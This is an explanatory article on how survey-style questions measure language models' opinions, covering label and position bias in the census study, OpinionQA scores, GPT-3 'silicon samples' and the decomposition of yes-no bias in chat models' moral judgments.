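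### A census questionnaire for 43 models

The researchers took 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey. The questions cover basic facts such as sex, age, race, education, health insurance, disability, military service, work and income. The Bureau publishes the answers of about 3.2 million people, which gave the researchers a reliable distribution of human answers to each question. They tested 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, including base models from the GPT-2, GPT-3, Pythia and Llama families and tuned models up to GPT-4. They asked each question separately in the OpinionQA format.

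Census questions are useful here because people's answers to them differ greatly in how lopsided they are. The population divides almost evenly on sex, but most people answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A model that reflected the population would be even on the first question and lopsided on the second. To measure this, the researchers used normalized entropy. For a question with $k$ options and probabilities $p_i$, it is

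$$H(p) = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i,$$

which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has the same share.

With the options in the Census Bureau's order, the entropy of a base model's answers hardly depended on the question. A given model's answers were spread about as evenly on the question about births as on the one about sex. Entropy instead rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. From these figures alone, one might have concluded that larger models represent a more varied population.

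Bias toward the label "A" explains most of the trend. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer put most of their probability on "A" regardless of which answer it labeled, so their entropy was low on every question. Larger models had a weaker bias, and many of them already spread their probability almost evenly across the options in the original order.

### Why the letter "A"

To learn where the bias comes from, the researchers shuffled letters and positions independently, 3,000 times for each question, on base models of up to 30 billion parameters. Every model had a statistically significant label bias and position bias on most questions. Label bias was more common, and small models were clearly more biased toward "A" than toward the first position. Position bias also declined more than label bias as models grew.

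One hypothesis is that small models favour "A" because it is a common first word in English sentences. To test this, researchers replaced the label "B" with "I", which is an even more common first word, and the small models then favoured "I" over "A". This suggests that after "Answer:" a small model is largely predicting how a sentence is likely to begin, not using the letter to stand for an option. If so, little in its letter probabilities could count as a response to the question.

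They next tried labelling the options with letters that are about equally common in written English, beginning with "R", "S", "N" and "L". The share of questions with a significant label bias fell somewhat, but with no letter standing out, position bias became considerably stronger. Using neutral letters therefore doesn't remove the need to vary both letters and positions.

### What was left after correction

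Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the orders of the options. The base models' normalized entropy was about 1 on almost every question, and the link between entropy and model size disappeared. In their example, the question about births, the model gives "A" 0.82 and "B" 0.11 with one order of the options, and "A" 0.80 and "B" 0.15 with the options swapped. After rescaling and averaging over the two orders, "Yes" and "No" are each within about 2 percentage points of one half, although the model strongly favored "A" in both orders.

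Tuned models behaved differently. Their entropy varied much more from question to question, though it was generally still higher than that of the census answers. To see whether this variation brought them closer to real people, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $P$ is the model's adjusted response and $Q$ the distribution it is compared with. The divergence is 0 if the two are identical and grows quickly when the model gives a substantial probability to an answer that is rare in $Q$. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of people answer "Yes" to the question about births. A model that splits 50–50 then has a divergence of 0.83. On a question where people split 49–51, the same model's divergence is only 0.0002.

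They averaged the divergence over the 25 questions and compared each model with the US population, each of the 50 states, and a uniform baseline that gives every option the same probability. All the models were closer to the uniform baseline than to any human population. Tuning did not consistently bring models closer to the census, although it clearly did for the largest ones. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but it was nearer to the census than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

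This comparison adds little to the entropy result for base models, since a model with nearly even answers must be close to the uniform baseline. It is more informative for tuned models, whose answers became less even without reliably moving closer to what people reported.

An entropy of "about 1" can also describe uneven answers, because entropy changes very slowly near its maximum. A 55–45 split has a normalized entropy of 0.99, and a 60–40 split, which a pollster would report as a clear majority, still has 0.97. With four options, the entropy is 0.96 when one answer has 40 percent and the others have 20 percent each. The census results therefore rule out strong preferences in the adjusted responses, but not moderate ones.

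### Why evenly divided groups look best represented

A model that gives 50–50 on every two-option question has expressed no view, but OpinionQA's alignment score can still make it appear to represent some groups better than others. The model scores a perfect 1.0 with a group that is split 50–50 on stricter gun laws, and 0.7 with a group that favours them by 80 to 20. It also scores 0.7 with a group that opposes them by 80 to 20, so it appears to represent two opposed groups equally well.

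Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern throughout their data. Each model appeared closest to the states whose residents gave the most evenly spread answers. The relation was roughly linear and held even before correction. It also held on the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, which together contain about 3,800 questions. On both, every model they tested was closer to the uniform baseline than to any demographic group or country.

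This gives OpinionQA's rankings a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the training text to favour any group. Santurkar and colleagues found base models closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. These groups have the most evenly spread answers when people are compared by income, ideology or religion. People aged 65 or over and widowed people, whom the researchers found poorly represented, have the least evenly spread answers among the age groups and marital statuses.

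The gaps behind the rankings are also small. For ada, a small GPT-3 base model, OpinionQA reports alignment scores of 0.820 with Protestants, 0.823 with Roman Catholics and 0.824 with people whose religion is "nothing in particular". The lowest score among religious groups is 0.781, for Orthodox Christians. The much larger davinci scores lower than ada for every religious group for which both have reported scores, which is odd if the score measures how well a model has absorbed each group's opinions.

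In the same table, davinci's score is 0.787 with Protestants and 0.759 with atheists. The order is reversed for text-davinci-003, a tuned model, which scores 0.694 with Protestants and 0.713 with atheists. Group entropy can't explain the reversal because the human answers are the same in both comparisons, so it must come from a difference in the models' responses.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order and label bias could explain the apparent shift of tuned models toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups. On the American opinion surveys, three large tuned Llama models did not follow the entropy pattern before correction but did afterwards. However, the researchers did not rerun the surveys on OpenAI's models, where Santurkar and colleagues had found the shift, because of the cost of OpenAI's service. Santurkar and colleagues had also reshuffled the options and reported that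 their main conclusions held. The entropy explanation is convincing for the rankings of base models, but it remains a conjecture for the shift in OpenAI's tuned models.

### Telling generated questionnaires from real ones

The researchers also had models fill in whole questionnaires. The model answered the first question, then received a summary of its answer with the next question, and so on to the end. They generated 100,000 completed questionnaires for each model, or 500 for GPT-4 because of the cost. They mixed these with an equal number of real census questionnaires and trained a classifier to tell the two apart.

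The classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time for every model, with or without randomized option order. When the researchers repeated the test with open models on questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, the classifier was right at least 99 percent of the time.

This test is demanding because a classifier needs only one reliable difference to succeed. That difference could be that far too many respondents had given birth, or that some had improbable combinations of traits, such as small children with doctorates. The result is good evidence against using such questionnaires in place of census data, but it can't show whether a model leans toward one side of a policy question.

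### From a uniform answer to "no opinion"

If a model would have answered "A" whichever option had that label, its answer expresses no view on the subject, though it may still influence a user who reads it. The letter experiments are a counterexample to OpinionQA's premise that "any response from the model (including refusal) encodes an opinion".

Inferring from a uniform answer that a model has no opinion is also unreliable, because at least three kinds of model would give an adjusted response of 50–50. The table shows hypothetical probabilities for "stricter" in the gun-law question, when "stricter" is option A and when it is option B.

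| Model | "Stricter" is A | "Stricter" is B | Average | Speaker is a Democrat | Speaker is a Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Is even in every order | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mixes many speakers' views | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The last two columns give the average over both orders once the prompt describes who is speaking.

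A model that always answers "A" will average 0.50 on any question, because each option is labelled "A" half the time. This is easy to see by checking the results for each order before averaging. A less extreme label bias can also hide a real preference in the average, as the earlier gun-law calculation showed. This concern applies mostly to the small base models in the census study. Many of the larger ones were already near even in the original order, so averaging did not cause their even results.

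Looking at each order separately does not distinguish a model that is indifferent from one that mixes many speakers' views. A base model learned from text by people who disagree, and an unlabelled question gives it no clue to who is answering. Its probability for an answer $v$ is then a weighted average over possible backgrounds $b$:

$$P(v) = \sum_b P(v \mid b)\,P(b).$$

If a model gives equal weight to Democratic and Republican speakers, and predicts that Democrats favour stricter laws with probability 0.85 and Republicans with probability 0.15, the average is 0.50. It would be misleading to call this "no opinion", because the model predicts a clear leaning for each party, and equally misleading to call it the model's own moderate view. The average also depends on the weights $P(b)$, so a model that gave Democrats most of the weight would lean toward stricter laws even with the same predictions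 for each party.

The census questions with lopsided answers help to separate these cases. A model that mixed speakers in roughly their real proportions would mostly answer "No" to the question about births. The base models did not, which is evidence that their letter probabilities were not reproducing a realistic mix of people. Researchers studying opinions can use such questions as a control. If a model splits its probability evenly on gun laws and also on whether a random person has recently given birth, the even split on gun laws is very weak evidence about opinions.

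Still, most of the 25 census questions ask for facts about an unspecified "this person", so the answers aren't opinions. A model could fail to reproduce the US birth rate in this format and still lean consistently one way on guns. The reruns on opinion surveys are more relevant, but they use the same lettered format and mostly the same measures, so an entropy slightly below 1 is just as hard to interpret there.

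### Near-even scores that still carry information

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), which shares two authors with the census study, tested whether near-even letter probabilities contain information. The researchers gave models ten facts, such as age and sex, about each of 160,000 real people from the census data. They asked whether each person's income was below or above $50,000, labelled the answers "A" and "B", and averaged over both answer orders.

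The base models' scores clustered around 0.5, as expected from the census study. The researchers then checked whether the small differences between scores tracked income, using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with an income above $50,000 gets a higher score than one with an income below that. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

The base version of Llama 3 70B had an AUC of 0.86, the same as its tuned version. A standard statistical model that the researchers trained on 1.5 million census records reached 0.79. So the base model's scores ranked people's incomes very well while staying close to even. Smaller base models did worse, with an AUC of 0.62 for Gemma 2B. Llama 3 70B was also among the base models with nearly uniform adjusted responses in the census study, so a uniform average in this format does not show that a model lacks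 relevant information.

A model's top-ranked answer could be badly misleading. The base version of Llama 3 8B had an AUC of 0.81 but picked the correct income bracket for only 38 percent of people, about what one would get by putting everyone in the higher bracket. Averaging over both orders had balanced position and letter, so the lean toward the higher bracket must have come from something else, such as the wording of the two answers. The level of the score was therefore unreliable, even though the differences between people were informative.

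For opinion research, this suggests looking more at how an answer changes than at how far it is from an even split. A probability of 0.53 for "stricter" is hard to interpret alone. But if a base model gives "stricter" 0.58 when the speaker is a Democrat and 0.47 when the speaker is a Republican, it clearly connects party with gun policy, even though both answers have a normalized entropy above 0.98. However, the experiment can't show that a model holds a view of its own, because the model was predicting income, which is a fact about the person in the prompt.

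### Predicting one answer from a person's other answers

The best-known evidence that a base model can reproduce human opinions comes from *Out of One, Many* (2022), which predates the census study. Using the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, Argyle, Busby and colleagues argued that a language model contains many distributions of opinion, and that a description of the speaker selects among them. They call artificial respondents created this way "silicon samples".

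In one experiment, the researchers wrote a short first-person description of each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of ANES, with details such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and interest in politics. Each description ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the Republican and Democratic candidates' names. The candidate with the higher probability matched the person's reported vote 85 percent of the time in 2012, 87 percent in 2016 and 89 percent in 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have learned the 2020 votes from reports about that election.

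The average vote shares were also close. For 2016, GPT-3 gave Trump 43.2 percent and the human participants gave him 47.7 percent. The largest gap in the three elections was 6 percentage points.

Much of this success depends on telling the model the person's party. Agreement was 97 percent for strong partisans, but in 2016 it was only 74 percent for weak partisans and 62 percent for independents. In 2020, it was 53 percent for independents, barely above chance. When the researchers removed both party and ideology from the descriptions, the remaining details together still predicted votes better than any one of them alone. GPT-3 therefore used a range of social cues, but the headline figures mostly reflect the well-known tendency of partisans to vote for their party.

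In a further experiment covering more kinds of answers, the researchers laid out each participant's 2016 answers as an interview, left out one answer, and had GPT-3 write it. The options appeared as words in the interviewer's question, without letters. They did this for each of twelve questions, including church attendance, patriotism and party. They then compared how strongly pairs of answers were associated in the human and GPT-3 data, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. GPT-3's associations were on average 0.026 weaker than the human ones, a result the researchers called "stunning". They didn't check how often GPT-3 got an individual's answer right, because they reasoned that two draws from the same distribution need not match.

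Some individual differences are considerably larger than the average. The association between party and vote was 0.48 among people and 0.37 when GPT-3 supplied the vote. The association between ideology and church attendance was 0.28 among people and 0.12 when GPT-3 supplied the ideology. Almost a fifth of the pairs include age, and agreement on those pairs means little. With ages from 18 to 90 and only 1,782 people in the analysis, age and an unrelated variable would have a Cramér's V of about 0.20 by chance, and the human values for age all lie between 0.18 and 0.25.

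GPT-3 was much worse at reproducing how common each answer is. In the interview format, 52 percent of its presidential votes were for "someone else", compared with 8 percent of people's. In its answers, 76 percent of the respondents were men and 0.2 percent had a graduate degree, when the real figures were 48 percent and 20 percent. "Someone else" was always last in the list of candidates, so position bias may have contributed to its high share. The same model had come within 5 points of the human vote share when it only had to complete a sentence with one of two names.

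### "Machine bias"

Unlike both earlier studies, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* that models can't replace people in research on opinions and attitudes, because the models' answers have a strong bias and low variance on each topic. The direction of the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. They call this pattern machine bias.

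Many critics had warned that models would favour particular social groups. Boelaert and colleagues agree that researchers should be wary, but think this is probably the wrong reason. A researcher could learn the direction of a consistent bias and allow for it. On their account, though, the bias changes unpredictably between topics, so a model that matches the public on taxes may not match it on religion, and the question of which group the model represents has no stable answer.

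The same model can show both low variance and the result of the census study, which found answers more evenly spread than those of any human population. A model that always answers "A" has no variance when the options are in a fixed order, but maximum entropy after averaging over orders. Its bias would also seem to change direction at random between topics, because "A" labels a different kind of answer each time. In a study with one fixed order, label bias alone could therefore produce what looks like machine bias. The bias can be attributed to the topics only if the model still favors the same answer when the options are reordered.

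Tuned models can also produce low variance because they favor one answer too strongly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave a tuned model 20 OpinionQA questions with five descriptions of respondents for each, in the style of Argyle and colleagues. When each of the 100 combinations was repeated 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time in 57 of them, and the average entropy was 9 percent of the maximum. Real people who fit the same description would often disagree. Cruz and colleagues found a similar effect in predictions of income, where tuned models gave scores near 0 or 1 even when the facts in the prompt left the income very uncertain.

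### How far the findings can be reconciled

GPT-3's adjusted responses were practically uniform in the census study, but most of its predicted votes were right in the voting experiment. Both studies tested the 175-billion-parameter version, so a difference between models can't explain why the results disagree.

The prompts differed in two important ways. Argyle and colleagues supplied a real person's characteristics or earlier answers, whereas in the census study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked about nobody in particular or showed the model its own earlier answers. Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-3 answer in words, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used lettered options. The latter tried other prompts, including an interview-style one, and got much the same results, but they kept the letters. Neither team varied only the letters or only the description of the person, so it is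 unclear how much each contributed.

The studies also measured different things. Predicting a vote from someone's party requires the right association between the two, but generating a realistic population also requires the right share of people giving each answer. In the interview experiment, GPT-3 reproduced many of the associations, but its shares for vote, gender and education were badly off. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly note that a model may be able to fill in a missing answer and still be unable to generate realistic respondents from nothing.

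A base model's uniform answers show only that the lettered question, asked without a described speaker, gives no usable estimate of how common an opinion is. The model may still associate particular opinions with particular kinds of people. Neither kind of experiment was designed to test whether it also has a lean that doesn't depend on a described speaker.

The success of silicon samples also depends heavily on the setup. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) repeated the interview experiment with 500 of the original respondents and 66 combinations of newer chat models, settings, prompt styles and personal details. Only 53 combinations gave enough usable answers, partly because some models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race. Among those, the correlation between the models' pattern of associations and the human one ranged from 0.23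 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 answers.

The old base model's associations were closer to the human ones than those of any newer combination. They differed from the human ones by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.08 to 0.19 for the newer combinations. The newer combinations' smaller samples probably account for part of this gap, since they make associations noisier.

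Predictions for individuals are also much weaker in other settings. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 19 preregistered studies in which researchers built "digital twins" of people from detailed personal data. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged about 0.2. Votes are unusually easy to predict from party, so the agreement of 85 to 89 percent is a poor guide to how well models predict other opinions.

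### Evidence from newer base models

Nobody seems to have published results from rerunning the census questionnaire on the base models of 2025 and 2026, and researchers still rely on the original result. For example, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tests models as survey respondents, cites it for the claim that correcting for order and labels moves answers toward a uniform distribution. Newer studies of related tasks give some indication of whether the original result still holds.

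*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined how models choose one of 30 numbers. It computed the exact probability of every number for 15 base models and their tuned versions, and in all 15 pairs the base model was closer to uniform. One near-uniform base model put 99.5 percent of its probability on valid numbers, so its evenness did not come from a failure to answer. Other base models were clearly uneven, including one that gave the number 17 a probability of 0.178, more than five times an even share. Choosing a number is very different from stating an opinion, but the study shows that evenness is still common, though not universal, in newer base models.

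Checking that answers are valid matters more when a base model has to write its response. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) asked models to rate descriptions of fictional people and drew 200 responses to each description. Base models gave far more invalid responses than tuned ones, and their valid ratings varied more from one draw to the next, so the paper warns against reading too much into their results. Wide variation can come from a model that mixes many speakers' views or from one that is not doing the task consistently.

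Newer base models also don't appear to have learned accurate population distributions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by comparing base and tuned versions of six models, including Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, against real distributions. All performed poorly, and the tuned versions did as well as the base versions or better. Even if a base model's answer averages over many simulated speakers, there is little reason to treat it as an estimate of public opinion.

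The strongest evidence that base models lean is that Ceron and colleagues found a match between stances and training documents in most of the base models they studied. Their models included Pythia 12B, which gave nearly uniform answers in the census study. If answers reflected only letter bias and noise, we would not expect them to follow the political content of the training text from issue to issue. Even so, a base model can show this match while leaning only slightly on each issue.

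## Separating judgment from wording in yes-or-no questions to chat models

Chat models tend to give more definite answers than base models, but a definite answer can still depend more on the question's wording than on any judgment. Yes-or-no questions have no option letters, but in practice the words "yes" and "no" also act as labels and can cause similar trouble.

Suppose a chat model is given the prompt "Do you approve of raising the tax? Answer yes or no." It may answer "yes" because it affirms what the question proposes (the verdict), because it tends to write "yes" (the word), or because "yes" comes before "no" in the prompt (the position). An ordinary yes-or-no question can't show which of these reasons produced the answer. The model's stance, meaning the course of action it favours, is different from all three. For example, a model that answers "yes" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do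 you oppose?" takes opposite stances while giving the same verdict.

### The yes-no bias

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares chat models with people on moral dilemmas. Each dilemma was worded in two ways, with "yes" supporting a course of action in one version and opposing it in the other. Most of the models leaned toward "no", so their advice flipped with the wording. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on it. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the change in wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

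The models also favoured doing nothing over acting, more strongly than people did. The usual wording does not separate this omission bias from the yes-no bias, because answering "no" to "Should I do it?" is also choosing to do nothing.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a final experiment in which Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed a strong yes-no bias, but the base version and a version tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. The researchers concluded that chatbot tuning probably causes the bias.

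Factual questions gave a different result. Bhatt and Ivanova's *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, which predates the RBCorr paper, tested 16 open models on questions such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The tuned versions were on average less biased than their base versions, and the direction of the bias varied with the model family, the questions and the prompt. This is compatible with the result on dilemmas, because a model that answers a balanced factual test correctly has to say "yes" half the time. Tuning that improves accuracy therefore also reduces bias on such a test, whereas a dilemma has no correct answer to limit the bias.

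Not all chat models lean toward "no". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models logic questions with known answers. Most models consistently leaned toward one answer, "yes" for some and "no" for others. Only nine beat chance both on questions where the correct answer was "yes" and on questions where it was "no".

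### Calculating the stance and the bias

Asking each question in two opposite wordings makes it possible to separate stance from bias. Let $p_+$ be the share of answers that favour a course of action when "yes" means favouring it, and $p_-$ the share that favour the same course when "no" means favouring it. The stance $z$ and the bias $b$ are

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

The stance and the bias both range from −1 to 1. Exchanging $p_+$ and $p_-$ leaves the stance unchanged but reverses the sign of the bias, so the stance is the symmetric part and the bias is the antisymmetric part. A positive $b$ is a lean toward "yes", and a negative $b$ is a lean toward "no". Suppose a model favours a tax in 60 percent of its answers to "Do you approve?" and in 90 percent of its answers to "Do you oppose?". Its stance is 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5, clearly for the tax, and its bias is 0.6 − 0.9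 = −0.3.

Because both shares lie between 0 and 1, $|z| + |b|$ cannot exceed 1. A very strong bias therefore keeps the measured stance close to zero, much as a strong label bias can hide a preference.

Braun (2025) tested five chat models on classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. The models first chose between two named answers, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause, and then answered the same question as a yes-or-no question. In English, the yes-or-no version produced 31 to 203 percent more answers on the "no" side, depending on the model. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun also asked whether the models disagreed that a clause was valid, so that "no" meant "valid". Braun concluded that in English the models lean toward "no" regardless of its meaning.

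Braun's own counts don't support that conclusion. For the "disagree" questions, he compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model had originally chosen "Void", although "no" now stands for "Valid". In English, Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" to 67 percent of the "agree" questions and "no" to 41 percent of the "disagree" questions. Both answers stand for "Valid", so the difference is a bias of +0.26 toward "yes". The same calculation gives a bias of +0.20 to +0.30 for four of the five models and −0.02 for GPT-4o.

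The models did answer "no" more often in the yes-or-no questions than they chose the corresponding named answer, but this has more than one possible cause. The answer that became "yes" had always come first in the original pair, so the models may have favoured it there because of its position. The yes-or-no prompts that Braun prints also all put "Yes" before "No", so they can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position.

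### Crossing the wording with the printed order

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates judgment from wording in an experiment with 1.35 million trials. It tests ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations that differ in model and in how much reasoning the request allows. All ten are chat models, so the experiment can't show whether tuning causes yes-no bias. The twenty dilemmas come from Cheung and colleagues' materials and set a cost-benefit choice against a moral rule. Several models refused two dilemmas about a vet, so the main analysis uses the other eighteen.

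In the basic pair of prompts, only one word changes. After the story, one prompt asks whether the model approves of the action and the other whether it opposes it. Huang also varies whether "yes" or "no" comes first in the instruction, which makes four combinations. If $b_{\text{yes first}}$ and $b_{\text{no first}}$ are the biases under the two orders, then

$$\text{word} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}}}{2}.$$

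The apparent bias, which a researcher would measure with the usual order, is $b_{\text{yes first}}$, the sum of the two parts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking has an apparent bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. It tended to choose the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever word came last. It answered "no" about 95 percent of the time when "yes" came first and about 74 percent of the time when "no" came first. With the usual order, its average stance could not have exceeded 0.09 in either direction, whatever answers it would have given in another format.

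The split is less certain than the total because nearly a fifth of Sonnet 4.5's replies contained no readable "yes" or "no", and most of these came from prompts that listed "no" first. When the prompt listed "no" first and asked about opposing the action, only 56 percent of the replies were usable.

### Verdict attachment

The word part still mixes two things, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels. A prompt might tell the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Other prompts swap the letters' meanings, the order of the letters, and "approve" with "oppose". The eight resulting combinations balance letter and position. The model's verdict attachment is then the share of affirmative verdicts minus the share of negative ones.

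GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had the largest value, +0.42, when run without reasoning. It answered "yes" 71 percent of the time overall. Huang's figures imply that it said "yes" 57 percent of the time when asked whether it approved of the actions and 85 percent of the time when asked whether it opposed them. A researcher who asked only about approval would report a small majority in favour, and one who asked only about opposition would report a large majority against.

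| Component | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias, "yes" first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word part | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position part | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, letters A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Pull toward the letter "A" | −0.40 | −0.12 |

A standard balanced test asks every question in both wordings, and perhaps in both orders, but always with "yes" and "no". It would rank Luna as nearly unbiased and Sonnet 4.5 as extremely biased. The ranking is correct for prompts with those words, but it is misleading as a general measure of how far each model's judgment depends on the form of the question, because with neutral letters Luna has the large verdict attachment and Sonnet 4.5 has almost none. Luna's attachment was nearly as large with the digits 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39), so the letters did not cause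 it.

Sonnet 4.5's result also answers the objection to this method that a lean toward "no" could be honest neutrality, since someone with no strong view can truthfully say "no" both to "Do you approve?" and to "Do you oppose?". A neutral model would keep choosing the negative verdict when a letter stood for it, and Sonnet 4.5 did not. Its figures for A and B cover only eleven dilemmas, but with the digits, which cover all eighteen, its verdict attachment was −0.13, still far from −0.70. Sonnet 4.5 did favour the letter "B", so new labels can replace one bias with another. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, likewise found that models' moral choices changed when "(A)" and "(B)" replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2".

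Luna's verdict attachment disappears when the answers are "yes" and "no", which is harder to explain. A bias toward the word "no" could be cancelling out the attachment, but it would have to be about as strong, and Huang's other labels show no such bias. When the labels were "I do" and "I do not", Luna was biased toward "I do". Alternatively, the instruction to translate a verdict into a code may change how the model answers.

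The verdict attachment also depends on the words "approve" and "oppose". Huang repeated the test with fully rewritten questions, in the style of Cheung and colleagues, where each version proposes a different action. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero with eighteen dilemmas, and its word part went from near zero to −0.29. The +0.42 is therefore a measurement of one model with one pair of verbs, not of the model's general tendency to say "yes".

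### Biases that decided questions conceal

As with option order, the wording matters most on dilemmas where a model is close to undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve,

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's stance according to its numerical ratings, $m$ is the shift that the wording causes, and $s$ determines how sharply the answer turns as the stance changes. A small $s$ means a decisive model. With $m = -0.1$ and $s = 0.1$, for example, a model with a stance of 0 has a bias of −0.46, while one with a stance of 0.8 has a bias of about −0.001. The shift is the same in both cases.

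A bias near zero can therefore mean that the test contained too few difficult questions. Gemini 3 Flash had an apparent bias of −0.03, but it was nearly undecided on just three of the eighteen dilemmas, and the fitted curves suggest sizable word and position effects in opposite directions. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had an apparent bias of +0.01 and was nearly undecided on seventeen, which is much better evidence that yes-or-no wording has little effect on it, but it still had a verdict attachment of +0.22 with the labels A and B.

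The test used only eighteen dilemmas, all of familiar types that may have appeared in the models' training data. As a check, Huang used the curves fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict its biases on ten new dilemmas before reading the answers. The average word bias was predicted to be −0.44 and turned out to be −0.49, while the average position bias was predicted to be −0.37 and turned out to be −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word bias and 0.39 for position bias.

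### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning before the answer reduced the most extreme biases. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 with a thinking budget of 8,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 5's shrank from −0.32 to −0.04 at maximum effort. But in Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort nearly removed the position part of the bias (from −0.13 to −0.02) and barely changed the word part.

Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22 across the three reasoning settings, but its apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, which alone would suggest that reasoning had no effect. GPT-5.4-mini's bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 with a little reasoning, then fell to +0.11 with more.

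A model may not reason even when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5 percent of calls and Luna on 60.5 percent. When given a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. A researcher who reports only the reasoning setting may be comparing two conditions in which the model did the same thing.

Results can also change with the date of testing. Between June and August 2026, an order effect in Sonnet 4.6's answers roughly halved, while the model's name stayed the same and its yes-no bias on the same prompts stayed at −0.273. Developers can change the systems around a model without renaming it, so researchers who combine data from different months need to repeat some of the earlier prompts.

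### Ratings and written decisions

Huang estimated each model's stance without a yes-or-no answer by having it rate how acceptable the action was and how acceptable the alternative was. Subtracting the alternative's rating from the action's, on a common scale, gives a value between −1 and 1. If a model gives the action 7 out of 10 and the alternative 4, the value is 0.3. Huang averaged this value over 24 conditions that varied the scale, the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should") and whether high numbers meant approval or disapproval.

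The ratings depend partly on the form of the question. For a given dilemma, the rating typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms. In the median configuration, about 90 percent of this variation came from the form and about 10 percent from random differences between repeated answers.

Huang also had the models state their decisions in their own words, so they didn't have to use an answer code. Separate models then recorded each reply as a choice of one course, the other, or neither. Two of these recording models, from different developers, agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies they both scored. They disagreed only about whether a reply contained a decision, and in the over 22,000 cases where both found one, they always recorded the same one.

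Huang then checked 120 difficult replies without seeing the transcribers' verdicts, and had the same trouble. Huang agreed with one transcriber in 88 percent of cases, and with the other in 78 percent, on whether a reply contained a decision. When Huang and a transcriber both found a decision, they almost always agreed on what it was. Disagreement about whether a reply contains a decision matters more for opinion surveys than for these dilemmas, because a neutral or evasive answer to a policy question is often the result researchers are interested in.

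Both transcribers found a decision in 97.5 percent of the replies, so models can commit without an answer code. But the one prompt that Huang quotes in full begins "You must decide" and asks for a single course of action, so the figure doesn't measure how often models would commit if the prompt let them decline.

Within each configuration, Huang compared the written decisions with the ratings across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, and the stance calculated from the balanced yes-or-no questions matched the written decisions equally well. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial action at +0.99, while the other models averaged −0.67. It also chose that action in its written decision, so its rating was probably not an artefact of the scale.

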